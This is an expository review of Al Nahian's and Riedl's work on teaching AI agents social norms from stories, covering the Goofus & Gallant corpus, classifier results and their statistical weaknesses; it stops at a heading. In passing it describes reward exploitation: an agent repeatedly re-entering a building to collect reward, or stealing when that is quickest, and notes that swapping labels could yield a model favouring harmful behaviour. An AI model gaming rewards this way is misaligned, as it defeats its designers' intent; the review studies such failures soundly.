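# Md Sultan Al Nahian's work on learning social norms from stories for value alignment

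## Al Nahian and the argument for learning norms from stories

Md Sultan Al Nahian is a computer scientist who works on value alignment, which is research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in ways that benefit people. With Spencer Frazier, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, he trained text classifiers on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip about two boys, Gallant, who always behaves well, and Goofus, who always behaves badly. The classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort descriptions of behaviour into socially acceptable and unacceptable. The group proposed that an AI agent, a program that chooses actions in a game, a simulation or the physical world, could use such a classifier in a new task as an initial bias towards acceptable behaviour.

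Al Nahian earned his PhD in computer science at the University of Kentucky (his homepage gives no date), was a postdoc at the university's Institute for Biomedical Informatics, and is now an assistant professor at Penn State Harrisburg. Alongside his alignment work, he builds systems that extract information from clinical text, answer medical questions and predict risks such as drug overdose. He justifies the alignment work by arguing that AI systems may violate human interests without anyone intending it, so agents have to understand human values before people can safely use them across many domains. He appears to have made no public statement on broader AI risk or on how governments should regulate AI, so his papers are the main guide to his views.

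The central paper is *Learning Norms from Stories* by Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2020). A note on its first page says Al Nahian and Frazier contributed equally. The 2019 preprint has the same title and note but lists Frazier first, so later papers cite the study as "Frazier et al. 2019". The underlying idea came earlier, from Riedl and Harrison.

In their 2020 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues define value alignment as the property of an agent that pursues only goals and activities beneficial to humans. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) analysed 172 papers and found that some did not define the term and that the definitions in the rest were diverse and often shallow. Al Nahian's group trained its models to recognise something narrower than benefit to humans, which is whether behaviour conforms to the norms a society expects.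 The group calls behaviour that conforms *normative* and behaviour that departs from those norms *non-normative*, whether or not the behaviour is right.

Riedl has acknowledged a gap of this kind. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, he distinguished a strong form of value alignment from a weak one. The strong form would stop robots from harming people even by accident, which he thought nearly impossible. He thought the weak form, in which systems share people's values and conform to them, was reasonable. Learning norms from stories is an attempt at the weak form, although the papers open with a definition closer to the strong one.

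### Rules, demonstrations and stories

The argument starts from the difficulty of writing values down. An open world has infinitely many possible bad outcomes, so no programmer can list them all, and a capable agent can obey all its rules while defeating their purpose. Al Nahian and colleagues take this point from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Riedl's example at the workshop was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid harm to humans but don't specify whether harm is physical, psychological or both.

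If people cannot write their values down, a machine might still learn them by observation. In imitation learning, an agent copies recorded human behaviour, and in preference learning, it infers what people want from their choices. The 2020 paper identifies several problems with this approach. What an agent learns from a demonstration tends to stay tied to that situation. Providing enough demonstrations takes a long time, and an agent that learns on the job may do harm before it has seen enough. People also find it hard to demonstrate *not* doing something; recordings of customers paying at a till, for example, contain no theft.

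The complaint about cost has independent support. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also judged it expensive to record people pursuing the exact goal a designer has set for an agent, and warned that data from a few demonstrators would bias the result. But their remedy had nothing to do with stories. They proposed using records of ordinary behaviour, whatever the people in them were trying to do, on the assumption that most human conduct is ethical. If people almost never take some action in a given situation, and the agent is more inclined to take it than they are, the agent gets a penalty. In one test a simulated robot crossed a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, past 16 babies, five of them crying. With the extra penalties and rewards it got better at avoiding the quiet babies and at comforting the crying ones. (The "human"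 records came from a simulated walker that followed those two rules 95% of the time, so the test says little about real people.)

The cost of demonstrations is therefore not enough to justify learning from stories. The main advantage of stories is probably that they depict bad conduct openly and often signal that it is bad, whereas Wu and Lin have to infer that conduct is prohibited from its absence in the data. Riedl told Vice that "we don't have a large corpus of moral behavior and immoral behavior", but that we do have stories about good guys and bad guys.

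Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, called the larger project "machine enculturation", which means instilling social norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers. He argued that protagonists act out the values of their culture in situations ranging from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. Stories can also state what a character is thinking, which no recording of behaviour does. People need no training to tell stories, and this mattered to Riedl and Harrison from the start because it would let people who can't program teach a machine.

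The last step in the 2020 argument is the *prior*. In statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence. Al Nahian and his co-authors use the word more loosely, for a bias towards acceptable actions that an agent would have before learning anything about its task. They thought such a prior might replace imitation learning, but would more likely make it easier. This fairly modest claim makes the classifier one component of an aligned system that still relies partly on demonstrations or human feedback.

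### The 2016 experiments

Riedl and Harrison first used stories differently, as a source of reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a number, the reward *R(s, a)*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Training searches for the policy with the largest total reward, the sum of γ^t · *R(s_t, a_t)* over the steps *t*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Nothing in this procedure refers to law or manners, so if stealing is the quickest way to the reward, the best policy has the agent steal.

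Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, proposed that an artificial intelligence able to understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly, and described preliminary work on turning stories into a reward. Their system, Quixote, starts from many short accounts of the same everyday scenario, written by crowd workers. Software groups sentences of similar meaning into events, then identifies which events must come before others and which never occur in the same story. These events, ordering relations and mutual exclusions form a plot graph. The system expands the graph into a tree in which every complete path is one permissible story. The agent's position in this tree becomes part of its state, and it earns a reward whenever it does something that moves the story forward. Without the tree, an agent rewarded for entering a building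 could keep leaving and re-entering it to collect the reward again.

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tried the method in Pharmacy World, a small grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring medicine home and could buy or steal it. The strong medicine required a prescription, and each medical examination had a one-in-four chance of failing to produce one. The agent earned a base of 10 points for each new event along an acceptable story, weighted by how many of the stories contained that event, and lost one point for every other state. After 200,000 rounds of training, the agent was examined, withdrew money, paid for the strong medicine and went home. If both the clinic and the doctor failed to supply a prescription, it bought the weak medicine.

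The experiment supports less than this encouraging result suggests. Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand (it allowed 213 stories), so the test used no stories by outside authors. They also argued that an agent without the story reward would be inclined to steal, but reported no run in which one did. Pharmacy World therefore shows that a reward built from a description of good behaviour can produce good behaviour, but not that a machine can extract that description from what people write.

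A second paper, *Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), introduced crowdsourced stories, with a bank robbery as the scenario. The simulation had a robber, a teller, the police and 97 possible actions. When the reward was for reaching any ending, the best policy had the police arrive at once and arrest the robber before he got any money. When the reward was for the robber leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register and left without dealing with anyone. Harrison and Riedl counted both as failures because success meant carrying out the robbery the way people tell it, and neither policy matched a plot in the stories.

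That is a reasonable test for video game characters, the paper's intended use, but an odd one for values, because it measures fidelity to the stories regardless of what they contain. The outcome also depended on how strictly the software matched story sentences to the actions available in the simulation. The system had 2,936 plots to learn from at a similarity threshold of 0.6, 52 at 0.7, and three at 0.8.

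In a comment quoted in the forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal after reading and emulating the stories". In Georgia Tech's press release of the same title (2016), he called the technique a primitive first step, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

### From a reward for one task to a reusable prior

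By 2020 Harrison had moved to the University of Kentucky. Crowdsourced stories were still expensive, so the new group used existing stories that nobody had written for a machine. Quixote had produced a reward, and from it a policy, for a single scenario. The new group instead trained a normative classifier, which labels a sentence about some behaviour as normative or non-normative. In principle, it can label any action that someone can describe in a sentence, not just actions in a pharmacy or a bank. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) later used it with agents in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*.

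The change lost information about the order of events. A plot graph represents that order, such as paying for medicine before leaving with it. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot tell whether "he leaves with the medicine" describes a purchase or a theft. Al Nahian and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that their models ignore context outside the sentence, and that this matters most for agents whose tasks run over many steps. Riedl's group has since returned to guiding agents with stories. In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) addressed cases where a designer cares how an agent achieves something as well as whether it does.

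### Objections to the premise

Riedl himself made one of the best cases against learning from stories. He noted in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that people write for other people and leave out whatever they expect the reader to know. A news report of a bank robbery gives the details that set it apart from other bank robberies, so a program that reads a thousand such reports may never come across what all robberies have in common. Every story worth telling is in a sense an outlier, and human readers can infer the ordinary expectation that the surprising event upset, but they do so with a lifetime of common sense that a program may lack.

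Another objection is that heroes break norms. In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (February 2016), the radio programme's host, Ira Flatow, suggested to Riedl that a machine raised on television would conclude that life is mostly shooting. Riedl replied that machine learning picks out the most prevalent patterns, that these tend to be the values a society cherishes, and that antiheroes make up a small minority of everything a culture has produced. He gave no figures for this. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his own point about outliers, published that same month. If stories leave out the ordinary and dwell on the exceptional, their most common patterns are a poor guide to what people normally do or approve of.

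A classifier also needs examples that someone has already labeled good or bad, and stories seldom state their norms outright. A villain may be charming for much of a story, and a program has no simple way to identify him as the villain.

The group answers all three objections by choosing its stories carefully. Fables and children's books are written to spell out what adult fiction takes for granted. In *Goofus & Gallant*, the hero never misbehaves, so everything Gallant does is labeled normative and everything Goofus does is labeled non-normative. Some readers of the 2016 work had reached a similar view. One commenter on the forum post argued that an AI, like a child, should first hear stories that clearly separate good from evil, and morally complicated ones later.

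In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) criticise larger collections of moral examples. They argue that text scraped from the internet carries the biases of online communities, and that both scraped and crowdsourced text often comes from people with no expertise in teaching norms. Their example is Delphi, a model that gives moral judgements and learned partly from Reddit material. Each *Goofus & Gallant* strip teaches one deliberate lesson. They believe this partly makes up for the small number of strips, fewer than 1,000, though they don't measure whether it does. They also admit that sorting examples only into normative and non-normative gives a coarse picture of a society's values.

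Choosing the stories deals with the objections fairly well, but it gives up much of the original ambition. On Science Friday, Riedl had described a long-term vision of a computer that would take in the stories of an entire culture, from television to novels, and reverse engineer the culture's values from them. A comic strip from one children's magazine is a very small part of a culture, and it probably has little to teach about, say, the duties of a doctor or an employer. The 2020 paper acknowledges that its models reflect Western, and specifically American, norms, and suggests retraining them on labelled stories from other societies where such collections exist. It also notes that anyone who swapped the labels could train a model to favour bad behaviour. When the stories are chosen by hand, much depends on who chooses them. Riedl had raised this at the National Academies workshop, saying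 that different cultures will need different agents and that somebody will have to decide what each agent reads.

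## Classification tests: recognising norms in text

The comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* has appeared in the magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s. Because manners have changed considerably since then, Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017 for their 2020 study, *Learning Norms from Stories*. They kept the text of each panel without the pictures, and replaced the boys' names with pronouns so that a model could not classify sentences by name. They labelled each sentence according to the boy it described. The corpus has 1,387 labelled sentences, half for training and half for testing.

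This way of labelling took little effort, because the strip's writers had already done the work. Each strip also puts both boys in the same kind of situation, so the topic of a sentence is a poor clue to its label, and a model has to rely on what the boy does. The drawback is that the label depends on the character, whatever the sentence contains. In their 2025 paper on the corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues give the example of a boy who says "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking a camera is bad and owning up to it is good, but the sentence can have only one label, and their model struggled with cases like this.

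### Results on the comic strip

Frazier and colleagues compared four kinds of neural network. A bidirectional LSTM processes a sentence word by word in both directions. A deep pyramid convolutional network (DPCNN), originally designed to tell positive text from negative, combines neighbouring words into larger and larger units. BERT and XLNet are transformers, language models already trained on a very large amount of general text. They represent a word differently depending on the words around it, which helps with norms because taking a turn and taking someone's toy are different acts. The group fine-tuned both transformers by training them further on a smaller dataset, the training half of the strip.

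Fine-tuned BERT did best, classifying 90.8% of the unseen sentences correctly. XLNet reached 84.6%, the DPCNN 75.4% and the LSTM 68.7%. BERT without this training scored 61.4%, not far above the roughly 51% a program would get by calling every sentence normative. About 700 sentences were therefore enough to train a general language model to classify sentences from the strip fairly accurately. In later papers the group calls the version trained on the strip the GG model.

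The study also reports each model's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which ranges from -1 to 1. A score of 0 is no better than chance, even if one class is much more common than the other. Fine-tuned BERT scored 0.818.

Twenty human participants labelled sentences from the strip too, and got 81.8% right. It would be a mistake to conclude that BERT understands manners better than people do. "Right" here means agreeing with the strip, and BERT had seen hundreds of the strip's own answers, whereas the participants worked from their general sense of how people behave. When they called a sentence normative, the strip agreed 92.5% of the time, but they rejected nearly a quarter of what Gallant did. (The published MCC for the participants, 0.277, is probably a misprint. Their other scores imply about 0.65.)

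In a later study, *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) collected 900 annotations of the comics. The annotators' judgement again differed from the strip's label in about one in seven cases, and removing these left 772 annotations.

### Transfer to plot points and science fiction

A normative prior is useful only if it works in tasks where nobody has labelled behaviour. Frazier and colleagues tested this with two collections of very different text. *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers, lists 1,462 plot points, or stock story events, of which the group kept 900 after removing racist and misogynistic ones. The science fiction collection came from fan-written plot summaries of series and films such as *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. The group picked 800 character-driven events from its 4,592 sentences, splitting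 any sentence that mixed good and bad conduct.

Neither collection came with labels, so five crowd workers judged each item. For *Plotto*, they were told to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. This is a slightly odd test of a norm, because readers expect burglary in a crime story and may be surprised by great generosity. For science fiction, the workers judged behaviour by the standards of the fictional universe.

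The group then dropped the items on which the workers disagreed. It kept a *Plotto* item if at most one worker dissented, and a science fiction sentence only if the workers were unanimous. This removed 38% of the plot points, leaving 555, and 44% of the sentences, leaving 445. Dropping disputed items is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it means the models were tested only on cases where people largely agree. An agent in real use would also meet disputed cases, and its accuracy on those is unknown and probably lower.

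The most important test was zero-shot transfer, in which a model labels the new text after training only on the strip. BERT had the best accuracy on *Plotto*, at 74.1%, and XLNet had the best on science fiction, at 73.1%. These similar accuracies represent different levels of performance because the two collections contain different proportions of normative behaviour.

The study doesn't state the class proportions, but they can be worked out from the published scores. Let *p* be the share of *Plotto* items in the positive class, presumably the normative one. BERT's recall (the proportion of positive items it identified) was 0.535, so it missed 0.465*p*. Its precision (the proportion of its positive labels that were correct) was 0.494, so its false positives came to 0.535*p* × (1/0.494 − 1), or about 0.548*p*. Together, these errors come to about 1.013*p*. BERT misclassified 25.9% of the items,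 so *p* is about 0.26.

A program that ignored the text and always gave the negative label would score about 74%, the same as BERT. The published scores fit a test on half the collection, 278 plot points, of which 71 were positive. On that test, BERT would have labelled 206 plot points correctly and the always-negative program 207.

So BERT's accuracy on *Plotto* is no evidence that it had learned anything. The MCC is more informative, because it uses all four kinds of outcome:

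MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

Here *TP* and *TN* are the correct positive and negative labels, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the misses. For BERT on *Plotto* these are 38, 168, 39 and 33, which gives an MCC of 0.338. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention, so BERT had picked up a modest but real signal. When it labelled a plot point positive, it was right about half the time, while a plot point picked at random would be positive about a quarter of the time.

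On science fiction, the same calculation gives a positive class of about 63%. XLNet's accuracy of 73.1% is ten percentage points higher than labelling every sentence positive would achieve, and its MCC was 0.427. With a test set of roughly 223 sentences, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. BERT's accuracy was only two points above the same baseline, although its MCC was 0.381.

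| Test | Model | Accuracy | Always giving the commoner label | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | BERT, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 51% | 0.818 |
| *Plotto*, zero-shot | BERT | 74.1% | 74% | 0.338 |
| *Plotto*, zero-shot | XLNet | 54.3% | 74% | 0.307 |
| *Plotto*, fine-tuned | BERT | 83.8% | 74% | 0.544 |
| *Plotto*, fine-tuned | XLNet | 83.8% | 74% | 0.552 |
| Science fiction, zero-shot | BERT | 65.0% | 63% | 0.381 |
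| Science fiction, zero-shot | XLNet | 73.1% | 63% | 0.427 |
| Science fiction, fine-tuned | BERT | 87.4% | 63% | 0.747 |
| Science fiction, fine-tuned | XLNet | 83.9% | 63% | 0.658 |

Judged by MCC, the two transformers transferred about equally well to both collections. XLNet's accuracy on *Plotto* was very low mostly because it gave the positive label far too often. Training on the strip mattered, because without it neither transformer had an MCC above 0.15 on either collection. The LSTM and the DPCNN did no better even with that training. "Weak but useful" would describe the prior shown in the zero-shot results more accurately than "strong", the word Frazier and colleagues use.

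The transformers improved a great deal when fine-tuned again on some labelled examples from the new collection. BERT reached 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on science fiction. Frazier and colleagues describe this as nearly the level achieved on the strip, which is fair for science fiction but generous for *Plotto*, where the MCC was about 0.55. They also write that fine-tuning improved every model, but the LSTM's MCC on *Plotto* fell from 0.146 to 0.064 while its accuracy rose from 63.6% to 73.7%, so it had mostly learned to give the more common answer.

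The study does not include a BERT model trained on *Plotto* or science fiction alone, without training on the comic strip first. Such a model might have done just as well, which would mean that the strip added nothing once a few hundred labels from the target text were available.

In their 2021 paper on agents, Al Nahian and colleagues write that the classifier reached 83% and 85% in zero-shot transfer, but the best zero-shot scores in the 2020 study were 74.1% and 73.1%. The abstract of the December 2019 preprint by Frazier and colleagues gives no figures, and its phrase "little to no additional training" covers both zero-shot and fine-tuned transfer. The 83% is almost certainly the *Plotto* score after fine-tuning. The 2020 study reports no accuracy of 85% on either collection, though fine-tuned BERT had a *recall* of 0.85 on science fiction, which may be the source. The error overstates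 how well the classifier transfers without fine-tuning, which matters because the agents in the 2021 paper needed it to work in situations that the strip never covers.

In *Fine-Tuning a Transformer-Based Language Model to Avoid Generating Non-Normative Text*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) also tested the classifier on machine-written text. They had the language model GPT-2 continue 300 sentences from the science fiction collection and hired 55 crowd workers to label the continuations. The workers agreed with the version of the classifier fine-tuned on science fiction 82.1% of the time. Much ordinary behaviour is neither good nor bad, but the comic strip, with one good boy and one bad boy, has no third category. Peng and colleagues therefore had to give neutral sentences one of the two labels, and they counted them as normative.

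### The 2025 results

In January 2025, Al Nahian and colleagues described the corpus as a public dataset and repeated the test on the strip with more training data, using 832 sentences for training and 555 for testing. BERT reached 94.05%, with an MCC of 0.881. This is about three points higher than in 2020, but the split is different, so the gain may come from the extra training sentences or from an easier test set.

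They also tested whether the classifier was just detecting sentiment, since Gallant's sentences might sound more cheerful. An off-the-shelf sentiment model scored 62.46% on the same test sentences. Tone alone is evidently not enough to classify them, but it does carry some information. The sentiment model's MCC was 0.258, about the same as BERT's in 2020 before any training on the strip. The comparison would have been stricter if the sentiment model had also been trained on the strip.

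The new paper added pictures, but older scans were of poor quality, so the illustrated set contains only 819 panels, from 2001 to 2017. The best model that used only the image scored 72.26%, the best that used only the text scored 72.90%, and a model that combined the two scored 76.77%. Al Nahian and colleagues call the improvement significant. The paper lists 164 test items, but the percentages match a test set of 155, the size used in the 2022 study. With 155 items, the combined model got 119 right and the text model 113, a difference too small to show that pictures help.

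The scores for text alone are more troubling. BERT got 94% on sentences from the full corpus but 73% on sentences from the illustrated part, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. A shortage of training data is unlikely to be the reason, since the illustrated set had 655 training examples and BERT had scored 90.8% in 2020 after training on about 690. Perhaps the text in the illustrated set is harder or contains labelling errors, or perhaps something about the full corpus makes its test sentences too easy. Until the cause is known, the figures above 90% deserve some caution, even as a measure of how well BERT learned the strip.

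### Context, culture and swapped labels

Frazier and colleagues don't propose a way to give their models context beyond the sentence. The lack of context probably hurt the transfer results, because the crowd workers judged science fiction by the rules of its fictional worlds, while the models had only a sentence with the names removed.

High accuracy can hide such weaknesses. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a collection of 12,000 short stories written by crowd workers. The classifiers performed substantially worse on contrast sets, which are slightly altered versions of existing examples. Al Nahian's group has not reported a similar test on the strip, though it would be easy to change one detail, such as whether the boy asked before borrowing the bicycle, and check whether the label changes.

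Much larger language models now recognise everyday norms without any special corpus. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate the appropriateness of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview. They asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average ratings, and its predictions were closer to the averages than any single participant's ratings were. Three later models beat at least 96% of the participants. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the people gave their own opinions. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. For example, people rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 9, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models missed what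 people usually read there, namely hymns and prayers, which would be another case of the missing-context problem.

These results weaken the case for using the corpus to teach a machine what Americans consider polite. The corpus still offers control over where the norms come from because, as the group suggested, anyone who wants norms other than American ones can retrain the model on another society's stories.

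That suggestion is still relevant despite the arrival of general models. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four of these models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size, and for many behaviours they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic. When the question named no society, the models' answers were close to those they gave for the United States, which did not match Americans' survey responses especially closely. A designer who wants an agent to follow Algerian norms therefore can't rely on a general model to represent them accurately,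 and local stories might help. But the group's classification studies all use the same American strip, and a long-running series in which one child is always right and another always wrong may be hard to find elsewhere.

Someone could also misuse the method deliberately, by swapping the labels before training and using the resulting model to make a text generator produce trolling or to push a robot towards harmful actions. Frazier and colleagues reply that they mean the prior to accompany learning from demonstrations, so further demonstrations of good behaviour might correct an agent with a corrupted prior before its training ends. This would help if an outsider had tampered with the labels and the agent's owner meant well, but not if the owner wanted the bad behaviour, since the owner also chooses the demonstrations. Such an owner could get the same effect without retraining by reversing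 the output of the finished classifier, and this works better the more accurate the classifier is.

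## Studies with human annotators: naming the principle behind a judgement

A classifier that labels an action non-normative does not identify the rule that the action broke. If the label is wrong, the designer cannot tell what caused the error or which extra training examples would correct it. Al Nahian and colleagues gave this as a reason for moving beyond two labels in their 2022 study of principle prediction. Their models had to predict the *normative principle*, the specific rule that an action upholds or breaks, such as "be polite to others".

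Zhao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *From Polarity to Intensity*, raised the further objection that two-label methods, including the group's, class both speeding in a city and killing a child simply as immoral. They proposed scoring how bad an action is. Naming the principle doesn't show how bad an action is, so a designer who knows that one action is rude and another is illegal still needs a way to rank them when an agent has to choose between them.

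### Principles in people's own words

The group hired crowd workers for four tasks. Some checked whether each comic showed acceptable behaviour, and 772 comics remained after this step. Others described the pictures in plain sentences, without guessing at anyone's feelings, and a third set corrected the descriptions. The last set saw the picture and its description but not the boy's name, and wrote which "social principle" he upheld or violated. Their instructions included a list of examples, from "Empathetic" to "Don't eat food off the ground". The group admits that this list was the most leading part of the materials, though workers could write anything they liked.

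Members of the group then independently sorted the answers into categories, repeating the exercise until they agreed. This gave 16 principles, which they cut to 13 by dropping the rarest. For a second test they merged these into eight. The published counts show that they put politeness into humility, and caution, patience and attentiveness into "sensibleness", which grew from 13 comics to 163. Another team might well have put politeness with respect, which would have changed which answers counted as right.

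The better of the two models used only text. It received the comic's words, the scene description, and a marker for whether the boy had upheld or violated the principle. The group trained it on 617 comics and tested it on the other 155. Separately, crowd workers read a scene description and the comic's words, then ranked the three principles that fitted best.

| Number of principles | Counted as right | Text-only model | Always naming the commonest | People | Choosing at random |
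|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | First choice | 32.3% | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| 13 | Any of the top three | 52.9% | 44.5% | 36.9% | 23.1% |
| 8 | First choice | 34.8% | 20.0% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | Any of the top three | 61.9% | 49.7% | 49.0% | 37.5% |

(The "commonest" baseline, worked out from the published class sizes, applies to the model's test. The random one applies to the people's test, where every principle counted equally.)

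Merging the 13 principles into eight barely helped the model, which got four more comics right. A program that always named the most common principle would also have got four more right. Adding the picture lowered first-choice accuracy to 27.1% and 33.5%. The group suspects that changes in the strip's drawing style partly caused the drop.

Al Nahian and colleagues write that their models outperformed humans on every measure. The models did score higher, but on a different test. Their score comes from 155 comics, whereas people judged only one comic for each principle, with 25 people ranking each one. A single odd choice of comic could therefore lower the human average a lot. None of the 25 people who ranked the cleanliness comic put cleanliness first, and only one put it in the top three. It is more likely that the comic was unrepresentative or strangely labelled than that adults can't recognise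 cleanliness, yet it counts for a thirteenth of the human average.

The model also had 617 examples from which to learn how the group sorted answers, and the participants had none. A participant who chose "respect" for a comic the group had labelled "politeness" was wrong only by the group's way of sorting. The model had a further advantage in a marker showing whether the principle was upheld or violated. The study mentions no such hint for the participants.

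Differences in averaging don't explain the gap. The published scores for individual principles give the people an average of 16.3% with 13 principles, so the 13.9% looks like an arithmetic error. Averaging the model's scores the same way, with every principle weighted equally, gives 29.7% with 13 principles and 33.6% with eight, still well above the people's scores. The model had evidently learned something about the group's categories, but the test can't show that it understands principles better than people do.

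### A fixed list and moderate agreement

For the 2025 corpus paper, Al Nahian and colleagues stopped using free text and started from a published taxonomy of 54 human values by Kiesel and colleagues. They ran the Kiesel team's value-detection model on the strip and kept the 27 values it detected, including "be responsible" and "be compliant". They then recruited 150 crowd workers to label 400 panels. Three workers labelled each panel, each picking the three most representative principles.

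Agreement among the workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the proportion of pairs of annotators who agree, and *P*ₑ is the proportion expected if everyone chose at random while keeping the same overall mix of answers. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If all 27 principles were equally popular, *P*ₑ would be about 0.04, and a kappa of 0.54 would mean that about 56% of pairs agreed. The calculation normally uses one choice per annotator, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled three choices per annotator.

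The group found that annotators disagreed because they interpreted the principles differently and because one action often fitted several principles. This variation reflects the nature of norms rather than careless work. The group nevertheless treated it as a defect because it left too few consistent examples of each principle to train a model.

Other researchers are more reluctant to remove disagreement. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, trained student annotators for two months but warned that pushing for agreement can suppress real variation in moral views. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, noted that majority votes can hide minority opinions and mentioned predicting the spread of judgements as an alternative.

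### Labels from GPT-4o

The group instead used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to label all 819 illustrated panels. The prompt contained a written description of the scene, the panel's text, and whether the action followed or violated a norm, which was based only on which boy the panel showed. GPT-4o had to name the two most representative principles and explain each choice. The group ran every panel five times and kept the most frequent answers. It treated repeated answers as a sign of confidence, but five runs of one model only measure its consistency and can't reveal an error it makes every time.

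Unlike a bare label, an explanation gives the reason for a judgement. In a sample from the slides for *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, a remark by Goofus violates "the norm of being polite" because it shows too little consideration for someone else's situation.

To check the labels, the group showed reviewers each panel's description with GPT-4o's two principles, and reviewers could accept one, both or neither. In a pilot with 50 panels, they accepted at least one principle 91% of the time. In a later random sample of 100, they accepted at least one 93% of the time and both 61% of the time. The two checks covered at most 150 of the 819 panels.

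Approving a suggested label is easier than choosing one. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the general tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. *The LLM Effect* (2024) discusses anchoring as a risk when people annotate text while seeing a language model's suggestions.

A model's suggestions can strongly affect which labels annotators choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. In the main dataset, about vaccine decisions in New York, 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested were also chosen by a majority of unassisted annotators. Among annotators who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its answers hadn't changed.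 The suggestions didn't seem to make annotators less attentive, since they failed the comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without.

Schroeder and colleagues at least let their annotators choose any label on the list, whereas the strip's reviewers could not pick any of the other 25 principles, even if one fitted better. Their 93% is good evidence that GPT-4o's suggestions are rarely absurd, but weak evidence that people would have chosen the same principles. A better test would compare GPT-4o's labels with those that crowd workers gave to 400 panels, choosing from the same 27 principles without seeing GPT-4o's answers. The group already had the crowd workers' labels, but the paper reports no such comparison.

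### What the classifier learned

The group fine-tuned BERT on GPT-4o's labels. The best model's accuracy was 52.9% under strict scoring, which required a match with GPT-4o's first principle, and 74.8% under relaxed scoring, which accepted either principle. Adding the scene description changed the strict result by one panel.

The F1 scores were far lower, at 19 strict and 36 relaxed out of 100. For one principle, F1 combines precision and recall:

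F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average F1 counts every principle equally, so a model that does well only on common principles will have a low average F1 but much higher accuracy. A model that found every case of about five principles and no cases of the other 22 would have the same strict recall of 19.6%.

The labels are also unevenly distributed across principles. Strict accuracy was 0.529 and the Matthews correlation 0.370. Together they imply that if the model's predictions were shuffled at random among the test panels, at least (0.529 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.370), or about 25%, would still be correct. That is possible only if one principle accounts for at least a quarter of the panels. The classifier is close to useless on the rare principles, some of which an agent's designer would probably care about.

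Even a better version would only partly meet the original aim of explaining errors, because the classifier that names the principle needs a verdict on whether the action is acceptable as input. In a new task, the normative classifier would have to supply that verdict. The principle would then be a second model's guess about the verdict rather than the normative classifier's reason for it.

The dataset also can't record that a character broke one principle and upheld another, because each panel has only one marker, followed or violated, which applies to both principles. For example, the boy who apologises for breaking his father's camera was careless and then honest, so two principles seem ideal, but both would have to be marked as followed or both as violated.

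Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, built a system for such conflicts that writes one norm in favour of an action and one against it. For a woman who stays silent about a crime, it produced "It is bad to be a snitch" and "It is good to speak up against crimes". This approach would suit the camera case better, but in the main tests this system also judged the action without using the norms it had written.

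### A small edited corpus or a large varied one

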